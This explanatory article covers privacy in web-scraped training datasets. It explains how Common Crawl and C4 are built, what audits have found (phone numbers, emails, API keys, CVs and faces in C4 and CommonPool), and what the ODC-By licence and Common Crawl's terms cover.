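# Privacy in Datasets Scraped from the Web: Licences, Filtering and the Removal of Sensitive Pages

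## What are web-scraped datasets, and how do personal details get into them?

A web-scraped dataset is a large collection of text or images that a program has copied from public websites. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on such datasets because a model needs billions of words of example text. Most open text datasets start from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has copied parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. To make each copy, called a web crawl, a program saves a page and then follows its links to more pages. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, explains that model builders train on filtered versions of the crawls because the raw ones contain too much hate speech, pornography and repeated menu text. They often reuse the same few filtered versions, including C4, the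 Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl.

Personal information is any information about an identified or identifiable person. EU law calls it "personal data", and the definition in Common Crawl's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is almost the same. A person can be identifiable without being named, as "the vet" is in a village with only one vet. An identifier is a string that points to one person or device, such as the email address jane.roe@example.org, a phone number or an IP address. Sensitive information is personal information that is especially harmful to expose, such as a forum post in which Jane Roe describes her HIV treatment.

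Two measures describe how well a program or a human reader finds personal details. Precision is the share of finds that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that are found. Suppose a batch of pages contains 100 phone numbers, and a program marks 80 strings for removal, of which 60 are phone numbers and 20 are order codes. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and removing the marked strings would also delete the 20 harmless order codes. Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, so 40 phone numbers would stay in the dataset and leave their owners exposed.

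### From a website to Common Crawl

Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, once published a description page for C4. The *Dataset Card for C4* includes one complete record as a sample, taken from klyq.com, a local site in Montana. The record advertises a barbecue class for beginners in Missoula and names the instructor, the team he cooks with and the day he will be in town, Thursday 22 September. Common Crawl's program fetched the page on 25 April 2019, years after the class, since the most recent Thursday 22 September was in 2016. Even this sample record contains personal information, apparently posted by someone other than the instructor, though the page is harmless and he was presumably glad of the publicity.

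Common Crawl selected that page based on links between domains, not on the page's content. Baack, who interviewed the organisation's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023, describes a database of 25 billion web addresses from which the crawler takes a few billion each month. It ranks them by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain is to all others in the network of links. A domain earns a full point for each domain that links to it directly, half a point for each one two links away, a third for each one three links away, and so on. Domains with higher totals are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of their pages. Each page gets its domain's score, with extra weight if the crawler has not visited it lately. A student's home page on a large university's domain therefore benefits from the university's score, even if few people link to the page.

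Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports a crawl of 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November. Uncompressed, the pages come to 382.14 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). About 768 million of the page addresses, a little over a third, were new to Common Crawl.

Several habits of the crawler keep private material out. Hanna (2022), in *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, asked the project's mailing list what it did about the privacy of people in the data. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, replied that there was no datasheet, and listed the precautions:

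- The crawler follows only public links, and it takes a sample of each site rather than a full copy.
- It sends no cookies, fills in no forms and runs no JavaScript (the code that many sites use to load content), so it does not log in to anything.
- It does not disguise itself as an ordinary browser.
- It obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.

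These precautions exclude email inboxes, bank accounts, patient portals, and forums that show their threads only to members. Baack adds that Facebook and other big social media platforms have long used robots.txt to keep Common Crawl out.

These tests are weak because they all concern access, not what a page reveals or about whom. A "public link" may also not be deliberate. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains to site owners that the crawler may have found their unlinked pages through links on other sites. Even the test of access can fail. When Nayak (2025) asked the mailing list about paywalls in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl answered that some work only if the visitor's browser runs JavaScript. The crawler doesn't run it, so it reads the article without detecting the paywall, unless the site has blocked it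 in robots.txt.

Another limit of robots.txt is that only the site's owner controls it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the person whom the data describes from the person who uploads it and the host of the site, who may all be strangers to each other. For example, an employer might post a staff list with direct phone numbers, a court or local newspaper might publish a bankruptcy notice, or someone on a forum might ask for advice about a sister's drinking and give enough detail for her neighbours to recognise her. None of the people described can edit the page's robots.txt file, and some do not know that the page exists. Two of the hundred largest sites in C4 hosted private copies of the Colorado and Florida voter registration databases.

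People also publish their own details for a narrow purpose. A job-seeker, for example, posts a CV with an address, a phone number and a work history for employers to see. Hong and colleagues found CVs, along with credit card and passport numbers, in CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images whose web addresses came from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl's privacy policy openly states that it collects and republishes people's names and contact details, along with anything else about them that anyone can read on the web without logging in or paying. Apart from spam, it does not try to sort pages by content. Its director told Baack that a page one user would want removed might be what another user is studying, so "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification." This is a reasonable position for an archive, but it means that whoever builds a dataset from the crawl must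 do any checking for personal information.

### Why "public" and "private" are not opposites

Copying a page that anyone can open can still violate privacy, according to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. It describes a flow by its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a parish newsletter might list members who are ill so that neighbours can visit them. If a scraper copies the newsletter into a training set, the people and the illnesses stay the same, but the recipients are now anyone who downloads the file, and the terms on which the parish shared the names are gone. A related idea is practical obscurity, the protection that scattered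 information has until someone gathers it. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists. Each arrest and conviction in such a record may be public in some courthouse, but the Court held that a single summary differs from records that a diligent searcher might find one at a time.

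A web crawl gathers scattered pages into one collection, but how easily someone can find a person's details there depends on the tools available for searching it. Common Crawl distributes its pages in huge archive files, which makes them awkward to read one by one. Baack describes this as part of its effort to stay within US fair use law. A search index makes pages easier to find. Alongside their study of C4, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a searchable version of the whole dataset online until the end of that year. They did this so that others could inspect C4, but the tool would also have let a visitor look up a name across 365 million pages.

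Some researchers see little harm in collecting what is already public. *Detecting Soft Skills in ML Engineering Roles CVs* (2026) uses job candidates' CVs from the open web. Its ethics statement argues that redacting them before redistribution would protect nobody, since anyone could find the unredacted originals with a search engine, and that the study adds minimal risk to what the candidates had already accepted. The argument is fairly strong for that study, because the candidates posted the CVs themselves and the analysis reports only aggregate statistics. It is much weaker for a general crawl, where the person described is often not the person who posted. The dataset also keeps its copy after the original is deleted, so someone who takes a CV down after finding a job is still in it. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to stop treating "publicly available" as a blanket exemption.

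### From Common Crawl to C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built C4 for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) because they wanted a lot of clean English text. Common Crawl was then producing about 20 TB of extracted text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. They downloaded the text from April 2019 and filtered it with simple rules. The right-hand column below follows from the wording of the rules, but Raffel and colleagues did not test for it.

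| Rule in C4 | Consequence for personal details |
|---|---|
| Drop a page unless a language detector gives at least a 0.99 probability that it is English | A court notice in French goes, one in English stays |
| Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | "Payroll: Jane Roe, 555-0142" goes, "Call Jane Roe on 555-0142." stays |
| Keep only lines of at least three words | A name alone on a line goes |
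| Drop pages with fewer than five sentences | A bare contact page goes, a biography stays |
| Drop pages that contain any word on a public blocklist of obscene words | An abusive thread about someone may go, a polite one about her illness stays |
| Drop lines with the word "Javascript", and pages with "lorem ipsum" filler text or a curly bracket | None, except by accident |
| Where a span of three sentences occurs more than once, keep one copy | A notice that ten sites copied stays once |

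None of these rules is designed to detect personal information. The line rules remove some of it incidentally, because contact details often sit in tables and page footers that lack closing punctuation. But because these rules keep full sentences, they also keep the personal information that is hardest to spot later, such as prose descriptions of a person's circumstances in forum posts, obituaries, case reports and news stories. Only the blocklist is meant to remove content that might harm anyone. It targets offensive language, but it also deletes many inoffensive pages, including some about gay and lesbian people.

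The barbecue page passes the filters easily because it has eight sentences on four lines, and every line ends in a full stop or an exclamation mark. The instructor's name stays in the text. C4 stores the page as a record with three fields: the text, the web address and the time of the crawl. The address also matters for privacy, because anyone reading the record can use it to find the original page or an archived copy.

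Raffel and colleagues released the code for building C4, but running it costs thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, made a copy that anyone can download. Its Hugging Face card lists 364,868,892 pages for training and 364,608 for validation, which developers hold back to check a model's progress. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, which covers Google's own build, lists slightly different figures of 364,613,570 and 364,724. There were about 1.06 billion English pages before cleaning, so cleaning kept roughly a third of them. It removed a larger share of the text, which Dodge and colleagues found fell from 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion, or from about 1,300 tokens a page to about 430. The cleaned dataset takes up about 750 GB, or 305 GB compressed.

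Patents, Wikipedia and large newspapers contribute the most text to C4, but it also includes many small sites. The programmer Willison (2023) found his personal blog in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens. Much of the text was already old in 2019. Dodge and colleagues took a million addresses from C4 and checked when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had first recorded them. Most dated from the previous decade, but some were ten to twenty years old. A forum post from a person's student days can easily be among them. C4 also predates the wave of robots.txt restrictions that, by Hong and colleagues' account, began in 2023, and blocking Common Crawl today does not remove a site's pages from a 2019 dataset.

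The last step is training a model on the dataset. Raffel and colleagues used C4 to train T5, a family of language models with up to 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training program hides stretches of a page and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at filling the gaps. Most pages probably leave nothing recoverable in the model, but models do memorise some passages and can reproduce them word for word. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted memorised training text from ChatGPT, including personal details. They also caution that a detail in the training data will not necessarily leak.

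C4's dataset cards give developers little information about these risks. In the early Hugging Face card, the section on "Personal and Sensitive Information" contains only the placeholder "More Information Needed", as do eight others, including those on bias and known limitations. Nobody had filled in the section, so it is not evidence either way about what the dataset contains. That card is now in the legacy section of the site, under Hugging Face's *c4*, with a notice directing users to Ai2's copy. Ai2's card, in the version on one branch of its repository in May 2026, covers the dataset's variants, download commands and licence, but has no heading for personal information. Neither does a proposed revision from June 2024. The fullest early account is still the study by Dodge and colleagues, who thought C4 probably contained personal information but left measuring or removing it to others.

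## How much personal information have audits found?

C4's 365 million pages contain about 19 million phone numbers and 8 million email addresses, according to two audits that broadly agree. To produce such estimates, an auditor runs a detector, a program that marks likely personal information, over the whole dataset or a random part of it, checks some of the finds by hand, and scales up the result. The hand check measures the detector's precision but not its recall, which would require reading the pages where the detector found nothing, so most audit figures are best read as minimums.

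### Names, phone numbers and email addresses in text

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (2023), Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues ran two detectors over every page of C4 and the Pile, an English dataset that combines 22 smaller ones. One detector was a set of regular expressions, which are search patterns like "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". The other was Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines search patterns with a machine-learning model for items such as names. Presidio marked 1.48 billion items in C4 and 3.41 billion in the Pile. It classified 97.3% of the C4 items as names.

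Subramani and colleagues checked 200 matches of each type from each detector by hand, and only 52% of the "names" were correct. The correct ones also include presidents, footballers and novelists mentioned on the pages. The other types matter more, but their raw counts are often badly wrong, so the table multiplies each C4 count by the precision from the hand check.

| Type | Presidio: marked | Correct | Estimate | Regular expressions: marked | Correct | Estimate |
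|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 22.3 million | 67.5% | 15.1 million |
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 9.0 million | 8.7 million | 74.5% | 6.5 million |
| IP address | 1.9 million | 26% | 491,000 | 1.4 million | 38.5% | 549,000 |
| International bank account number | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 53,806 | 7.5% | 4,000 |
| Payment card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 344,771 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
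| US bank account number | 7.1 million | 0.5% | 36,000 | not tried | | |
| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 0 | 5.3 million | 0% | 0 |

The detectors do well on email addresses and phone numbers because these have a rigid layout. A payment card number is only a long run of digits, and most of what the detectors marked as cards, bank accounts or social security numbers were book numbers, property listings, part numbers or phone numbers. Presidio also repeatedly marked a single colon as an IP address.

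The two estimates for payment cards are close, but they rest on very few real finds. A precision of 0.5% means that one find in 200 was real, so the true share could plausibly lie between about 0.01% and 2.8%, which would put the number of cards between about 40 and 9,500. The zeros for social security numbers don't prove that there are none. When 200 checks turn up nothing, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% (the usual rule is three divided by the number of checks), and 1.5% of Presidio's 2.4 million finds is about 35,000. Some certainly exist, because Subramani and colleagues found a page in C4 that listed the full names, locations and social security numbers of dead people.

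They also read the 100 C4 pages with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names and phone companies. Eight were voter lists from US states including Florida and Michigan, with names, addresses and voter identification numbers. Another eight matched IP addresses to companies, five were family trees, and five were logs of bank transactions that showed the account number but not the holder's name. On the other 43 pages, the detectors had mistaken things like product codes and map coordinates for personal information.

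Pages like these are rare. About 98% of the pages with any detected personal information had six or fewer items, so most of the personal information in C4 is spread across a very large number of ordinary pages. Deleting the hundred or even thousand pages with the most items would protect the people listed on them but hardly change the totals.

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) extended the count to ten datasets but looked only for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. They took their regular expressions from Subramani and colleagues, tightened the one for phone numbers, and added rules against common mistakes, such as ignoring a number if "ISBN" appears within 50 characters of it. They then checked up to 100 matches of each type in each dataset. The table gives their estimates for six of the ten datasets, with the precision in brackets. Four of the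 six consist mostly or wholly of text from Common Crawl. The exceptions are the Pile and OpenWebText, which copies pages that Reddit users linked to.

| Dataset | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses | Emails per million tokens | Phones per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 796,000 (56%) | 50 | 128 |
| mC4-en | 201 million (92%) | 4.07 billion (66%) | 97.9 million (44%) | 74 | 1,505 |
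| OSCAR | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) | 132 | 225 |
| The Pile | 19.9 million (43%) | 38.0 million (65%) | 4.1 million (48%) | 70 | 133 |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.3 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) | 34 | 69 |
| OpenWebText | 364,000 (99%) | 533,000 (87%) | 70,000 (54%) | 47 | 69 |

The last two columns divide the estimates by the token counts that Elazar and colleagues give for each dataset. They appear to have mixed up the counts for C4, mC4-en and OSCAR in their own table of rates, which makes C4's rates look almost eighteen times lower than they are. With the counts corrected, mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual version of C4, still has by far the most phone numbers per token, but OSCAR has the most email addresses per token.

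For C4, the estimates for phone numbers and email addresses are close to those from Presidio, which is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right. Other estimates are less reliable. In S2ORC, a dataset of scientific papers, Elazar and colleagues estimate 1.4 million phone numbers at 100% precision, but they checked only one phone number to measure that precision.

The number of identifiers also doesn't show how many people are exposed. Shops and government offices have phone numbers too, and C4 includes pages from a reverse-lookup site that generates one page for each number. The patterns also miss personal information. The phone pattern matches groups of three, three and four digits, as in North America, so it misses most numbers in the layouts that other countries use. No pattern covers names or home addresses. Better detectors have followed, including those in *Personal Information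 Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026), which notes that many training datasets still come without any documentation of personal information.

### Websites and working access keys

Audits can also examine which sites a dataset's text came from. In April 2023 the *Washington Post*, working with researchers at Ai2, published an analysis of the 15 million websites in C4 and let readers search for a site. A reporter at VentureBeat found a personal music website in the dataset, along with nearly every publication the reporter had written for.

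Ranking the sites by their number of tokens is a good way to find whole sites made of personal records, such as the copies of the Colorado and Florida voter databases among the hundred largest, but a poor way to find personal information elsewhere. The blog that Willison looked up supplies 0.0001% of the tokens, and almost 15 million sites rank below it. A site's name and size also reveal little about its individual pages. A local newspaper's court reports, for example, can contain sensitive personal information.

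Web developers sometimes leave API keys, the long strings that programs use to log in to online services, in a page's code by mistake. A key seldom contains personal information itself, but it can give access to a system that holds some. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl of 2.67 billion pages with a tool that tries each suspected key or password on the service it belongs to. He found 11,908 that still worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The largest group, nearly 1,500 keys, were for Mailchimp, a service that companies use to email their customers. A thief could use such a key to copy data or send fraudulent messages.

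Trying each key leaves almost no doubt that the keys counted are real, a level of precision that no other audit of personal information can match. The count excludes expired keys and any kind of key that the tool cannot test. The title is overstated, because Leon scanned the raw crawl, not the text that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained on. Many of the keys were in the pages' HTML and JavaScript, and C4's rules discard most such code, so few of those keys probably reached C4. Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes the scanning tool.

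A later academic study, *Keys on Doormats* (2026), examined 10 million popular websites as they ran and found 1,748 valid keys to 14 services. This smaller count is consistent with Leon's, since Leon's tool detected 219 kinds of secret. After the researchers alerted those responsible, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks. Leon persuaded the most affected services to cancel or replace several thousand keys. Cancelling a key makes every copy of it in old crawls useless, but personal information such as a date of birth cannot be cancelled.

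### Documents and faces in CommonPool

Text audits miss whatever is inside a picture, including most scans of passports and many CVs. CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, came out in April 2023 for research on how to choose training images. Its makers published only the captions and the images' web addresses, so each user downloads the pictures with a script. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version, a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million pairs, and found that 21.4% of the links no longer worked.

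The researchers used software to transcribe text in the images, then searched the transcripts and captions with Presidio and lists of keywords. Presidio again marked many random strings as identity or account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by hand and counted only what they could confirm. They found photographs and screenshots of payment cards with the holder's full name and security code, passports from several countries, US driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates. They did not estimate how many of these the full dataset contains.

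Hong and colleagues confirmed 142 pairs whose captions linked a full name to a sexual orientation, a religion, or a race or ethnicity. These often came from news sites and blogs. Some of the people named were celebrities, but others had probably given the details for a particular article. Another caption named a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed and gave the child's medical condition. Photographs can also carry hidden data from the camera. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The researchers re-read 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in the hidden data.

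To count CVs, the researchers searched the transcribed text for words such as "curriculum vitae". They found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After they removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and images that were not CVs, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a CV as real only if a LinkedIn profile, news story or similar page matched it on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. They confirmed 168 CVs this way.

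Most of the 168 images showed a phone number, an email address and a physical address. Some also showed a date of birth, a passport or driving licence number, a disability or a criminal record. Several included information about other people, including referees, a father, and children whose dates of birth appeared. Bing's image servers, Pinterest and SlideShare together accounted for 134 of the images. Such sites often hold copies, so a job-seeker who deletes the original may leave copies online.

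CommonPool's makers had tried to protect people by blurring faces. Before release, they ran a face detector called SCRFD over the images and stored the position of each face it found. The download script blurs those areas unless the user turns the option off, though a user could also use the positions to cut the faces out. In the makers' own test, SCRFD had a recall of 90.5%, slightly below the 93.8% of Rekognition, Amazon's commercial detector.

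Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had detected none. On inspection, 854 showed real human faces, 357 drawings or cartoons, and 234 no face. SCRFD had detected at least one face in about 25,000 of the same images, so 854 is comparatively few, but across the full dataset it corresponds to more than 100 million pictures. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, and a stranger would struggle to recognise someone from those alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

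### From a sample to 12.8 billion images

The CV sample was one thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 confirmed CVs in it give an estimate of about 168,000 for the whole dataset. The count would vary from one random sample to another, and for rare items the typical size of that variation, known as the standard error, is roughly the square root of the number found. Here it is about 13 CVs in the sample, or about 13,000 in the whole dataset.

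A 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors either way. Hong and colleagues made several estimates at once, which raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value, so they widened every interval to about two and a half standard errors either way. For the estimate of 168,000, this gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The "at least 136,000" in their summary is the lower end.

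For faces, the sample was 100,000 images, so each find stands for 128,000 images in the full dataset, and the 854 finds stand for about 109 million. The reported range of 100 to 119 million allows a margin of two and a half times the square root of 854, which scales up to a little over 9 million images. By the same calculation, the 52 unblurred faces with names would correspond to between about 4 and 9 million images.

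The margin of error is 19% for CVs and under 9% for faces, even though the face sample was 128 times smaller, because the margin depends on how many cases the audit finds. A single confirmed passport in the one-in-a-thousand sample would suggest 1,000 in CommonPool, but with a standard 95% interval of about 25 to 5,600. The audit is therefore good evidence that very rare documents are present, but weak evidence of how many there are.

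These intervals account only for sampling error, and the search itself is a larger source of uncertainty. If all 805 plausible CVs were real, the estimate would be 805,000, not 168,000. Hong and colleagues counted a CV as real only if they could find the person online, which excludes anyone without a public profile. They also found about 14,000 more images by searching captions but had no time to check them. However, the estimate counts images, so it may overstate the number of people, since 20 of the 168 CVs appeared on more than one image site. The face estimate omits any image in which both detectors missed the face, and any group photograph in which SCRFD blurred one person and overlooked another. The true number of images is probably well above the interval for both CVs and faces.

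### Details with no fixed format

None of these methods would reliably find the sentence "My brother has been in and out of psychiatric wards since he was nineteen." It contains no name or number, and the same fact could be worded in many ways. Hong and colleagues' keyword lists catch some statements of religion or sexual orientation, but only next to a full name and mostly in English.

In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) began with 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl and kept the 1.06 million in which a program found a person's name. Two small language models then checked these texts for information that Japanese law treats as sensitive, such as illness, disability and criminal record. The researchers gave the 2,373 texts that both models flagged to a larger model and, after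 some corrections by hand, had 1,216 texts labelled as sensitive. The most common labels were medical history (377) and disability (316).

The procedure identified about one text in 2,100 as sensitive, but it was designed to collect clean training examples of such texts rather than measure how common they are. One of the small models, Gemma, flagged 72,262 texts by itself, and 11 of the 100 checked by hand were correct. That implies about 7,900 sensitive texts, or one in 330, although the small sample leaves a range of roughly 4,000 to 13,600. This estimate excludes the 1.55 million texts without a detected name, some of which may still identify someone.

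Combinations of facts are even harder to count. As a first step, Subramani and colleagues checked how often different types of personal information occurred within 200 characters of each other. In C4, almost 2.5% of the items Presidio flagged were this close to an item of another type, and usually one of the two was a name. That is about 37 million items, though many of the "names" among them will be false positives.

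The measure depends on the detector recognising each item, and facts that identify someone when combined may not look like personal information separately. Subramani and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney concluded that gender, date of birth and postal code together are enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Many people share each of these facts, so a detector that marked every mention of them would flag a large part of the web.

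The facts may also be on different pages. Suppose someone writes about her epilepsy on a forum under a nickname, and uses the same nickname on another site to post her running club's results. Anyone who searches the dataset for the nickname can connect the two posts, but an audit that examines one page at a time would count neither.

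## What does an open data licence allow, and what does it leave out?

Anyone can download C4, with its millions of phone numbers and email addresses, under an open data licence. With such a licence, a dataset's publisher lets everyone copy, change and share the dataset under a few conditions. But publishers can only grant rights they hold. People who wrote the scraped pages keep their copyright, and people described in those pages keep whatever rights privacy law gives them.

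### Two sets of terms on one dataset

Ai2 released its copy of C4 under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By). According to C4's dataset card, Common Crawl's terms of use also bind users "in respect of the content contained in the dataset". ODC-By covers the collection, meaning the choice of 365 million pages and their arrangement into records. The content is the text of each page, such as an advertisement for a barbecue class.

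The law protects some collections in their own right, though often weakly. Copyright covers how items are selected and arranged, if that selection and arrangement is original enough. Creative Commons, the non-profit that drafts the CC licences, gives two American examples in which courts found an alphabetical telephone directory too unoriginal for copyright but accepted an organised directory of Chinese-American businesses. The telephone directory consisted almost entirely of names and numbers, so a list that isn't protected by copyright can still be full of personal information.

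EU law adds a database right, which protects the maker's investment even in an unoriginal database. It lets the maker stop others from extracting and reusing a substantial part of the contents. Few countries outside the EU have anything similar. Under Article 11 of the EU's Database Directive, the right belongs only to nationals and residents of member states and to companies formed and based there, so Ai2, in Seattle, probably has no database right in C4. However, Creative Commons points out that ODC-By is also a contract, so it may create duties even in countries without a database right.

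Many people overlook that an open licence on a dataset may cover the collection but not the texts in it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gives the example of Dolma, another Ai2 dataset, which many believe to be openly licensed because it carries ODC-By, although the texts in it are not. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) calls ODC-By a "collection license" when it is used this way, and lists two more large web datasets that carry it, FineWeb and TxT360. According to *Dynaword* (2025), some other publishers' licences cover only a dataset's packaging, metadata and annotations.

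### ODC-By, clause by clause

The full text of the licence is in SPDX's public catalogue of standard licences, under *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0*. The preamble limits the licence to rights over the database and includes a warning that privacy or data protection rights may apply to information in the contents, which users may have to clear separately. Clause 2.4 makes the same limit a term of the agreement. The licence doesn't cover copyright, patents, data protection, privacy or personality rights (such as control over the use of one's name or face), all of which may apply to individual items.

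Suppose C4 contains a forum post in which Jane Roe describes her HIV treatment. C4's licence, ODC-By, permits a company to copy the collection. It does not give the company a copyright licence for the post, and it does not affect whether the company may store or use information about Jane's health.

Clause 3.1 of ODC-By grants a worldwide permission, free of charge. It expressly includes commercial use and excludes no field of activity, so a university hospital and a website that sells profiles of private individuals receive the same permission. Only privacy law or some other rule outside ODC-By could stop the website from searching C4 for people's details.

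Under clauses 4.2 to 4.4, anyone who publishes C4, or a database derived from it, must do so under ODC-By, include the licence or a link to it, and keep existing rights notices intact. Clause 4.2 does not require a description of changes, so someone who publishes an altered version of C4 need not say whether they removed personal details. Under clause 4.4, each recipient gets a licence directly from the original licensor, and the person who passes the data on may not add restrictions.

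Clause 4.3 has a lighter rule for a "Produced Work", meaning a text, image or other work that results from using the contents. For example, someone who publishes a chart of the most common words in C4 only has to include a notice naming the dataset and its licence. It is unclear whether a language model trained on C4 is also a Produced Work, because the definition refers to using the contents "via a search or other query", which doesn't fit training well.

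Ai2 also takes on very little legal risk. Under clause 7.1, it supplies the database "as is", with no warranty that it has good title to the database, that the database infringes nobody's rights or that it is accurate. Clause 8.1 excludes liability for losses as far as the law allows. A company that is successfully sued over a page in C4 will probably be unable to recover the money from Ai2 under the licence.

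Under clause 9.5 of ODC-By, Ai2 may stop distributing C4 or release it on different terms, but people who already have it keep their licence unless they breach it. So if Ai2 deleted Jane's post and published a new version, a company that already had the old version could keep using it under ODC-By. Privacy law might still oblige the company to delete the post.

### What Common Crawl's terms add

Other people hold the copyright in the pages that Common Crawl collects, and Common Crawl does not and cannot license their contents. Jen English of Common Crawl explained this after Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry About Accessing Common Crawl Data for Commercial Use*, asked the project's mailing list in March 2025 about a commercial product, assuming that a CC BY 4.0 licence covered the crawl. However, Sebastian Nagel (2018) had told an earlier enquirer that the terms do not exclude commercial use, provided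 that the user follows them and breaks no law.

Common Crawl's terms govern use of the archive more than they license the pages in it. They include an indemnity that requires users to cover Common Crawl's damages, fines and reasonable legal fees. Because ODC-By also provides no warranty, most of the legal risk falls on whoever uses the data. In *ReGKG-2025*, a dataset of news records recovered from web archives, Klimin (2026) describes the terms as requiring respect for third parties' rights and warning that separate terms may apply to the content. "Third parties' rights" is broad enough to include privacy, but the requirement adds little to what the law already demands.

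When Hanna asked Common Crawl's mailing list about privacy in 2022, a member named Tom Morris replied that the terms also forbade users to mine personally identifiable information. Morris was not speaking for Common Crawl, and he advised anyone planning large-scale training to ask their own lawyers. A ban worded that way would not fit the problem well. Read literally, it might prohibit an audit that only counts phone numbers, but it would not cover a developer who republished Jane's post without searching for anything.

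Morris's description may also be out of date. Common Crawl's *March/April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced improved legal documents and a public repository that tracks changes to them. C4's card links to the terms without naming a version, so it doesn't show whether a person who downloaded C4 in 2022 must follow the terms of that year or today's. Anyone who needs to be certain about an old download would have to compare the versions.

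### May anyone republish crawled text?

In an older, undated FAQ, Common Crawl tells users that they generally may not republish crawl data unless fair use allows it. It also tells them to respect the terms of the crawled sites. Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

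C4 looks like the kind of republication that the FAQ rules out, but there are reasons on both sides, and the two positions may be compatible.

Common Crawl is cautious because it too relies on fair use, and it cannot promise that this defence will also protect everyone who republishes its data. A republisher might, for example, copy whole sites and sell them in competition with their owners.

The case for C4 starts with the fair use exception in the FAQ. Researchers use C4 to study language and train models, and few people would read it instead of visiting the original sites. An open copy also lets people who can't spend thousands of dollars rebuilding the dataset inspect the text that models have learned from. But C4 reproduces most of the prose on many pages, and anyone can read it in the dataset. Ai2 does not argue either side in its card, and leaves open whether copying any given page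 is lawful.

Common Crawl now takes a more permissive tone. Its current FAQ contains no general ban on republication, and Common Crawl describes the terms there as having as few restrictions as possible, mainly to prevent abusive or illegal use. In a blog post about British copyright law, it argues that the right to read a text should include the right to mine it, because a computer's copies are incidental to reading. That is a reasonable argument for letting a company analyse pages or train on them, but weaker support for publishing C4, since a public copy lets other people read the pages as well.

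Site owners have become less willing to accept either use. Common Crawl now tells its users which material owners have asked it to exclude, and Press Gazette has reported publishers' complaints that Common Crawl was slow to comply. These are mostly copyright disputes. Jane Roe would be just as exposed if a court found that C4 makes fair use of a forum's text.

### An example: re-releasing 1,000 pages

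Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 pages from C4, deletes the 40 she judges sensitive, and publishes the other 960. Her duties under ODC-By depend partly on whether she has used a "substantial" part of C4. Clause 6.2 leaves lawful users free to extract and reuse insubstantial parts for any purpose, subject to other rights over the contents.

By quantity, 1,000 pages are about 0.0003% of C4. But the licence defines "substantial" by quantity, quality or both, and Creative Commons advises that there is no clear rule and that the answer depends on local law. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance on quality in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), a case about a bookmaker's use of racing data. The court held that quality refers to the database maker's investment in the part taken, not to that part's own value.

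The same filters processed every page in C4, so her pages' share of the investment is about equal to their share of the dataset's pages. If C4 cost $5,000 to build, the share for 1,000 pages would be 1.4 cents. On this reasoning, her pages are almost certainly not a substantial part of C4, however sensitive some of them may be.

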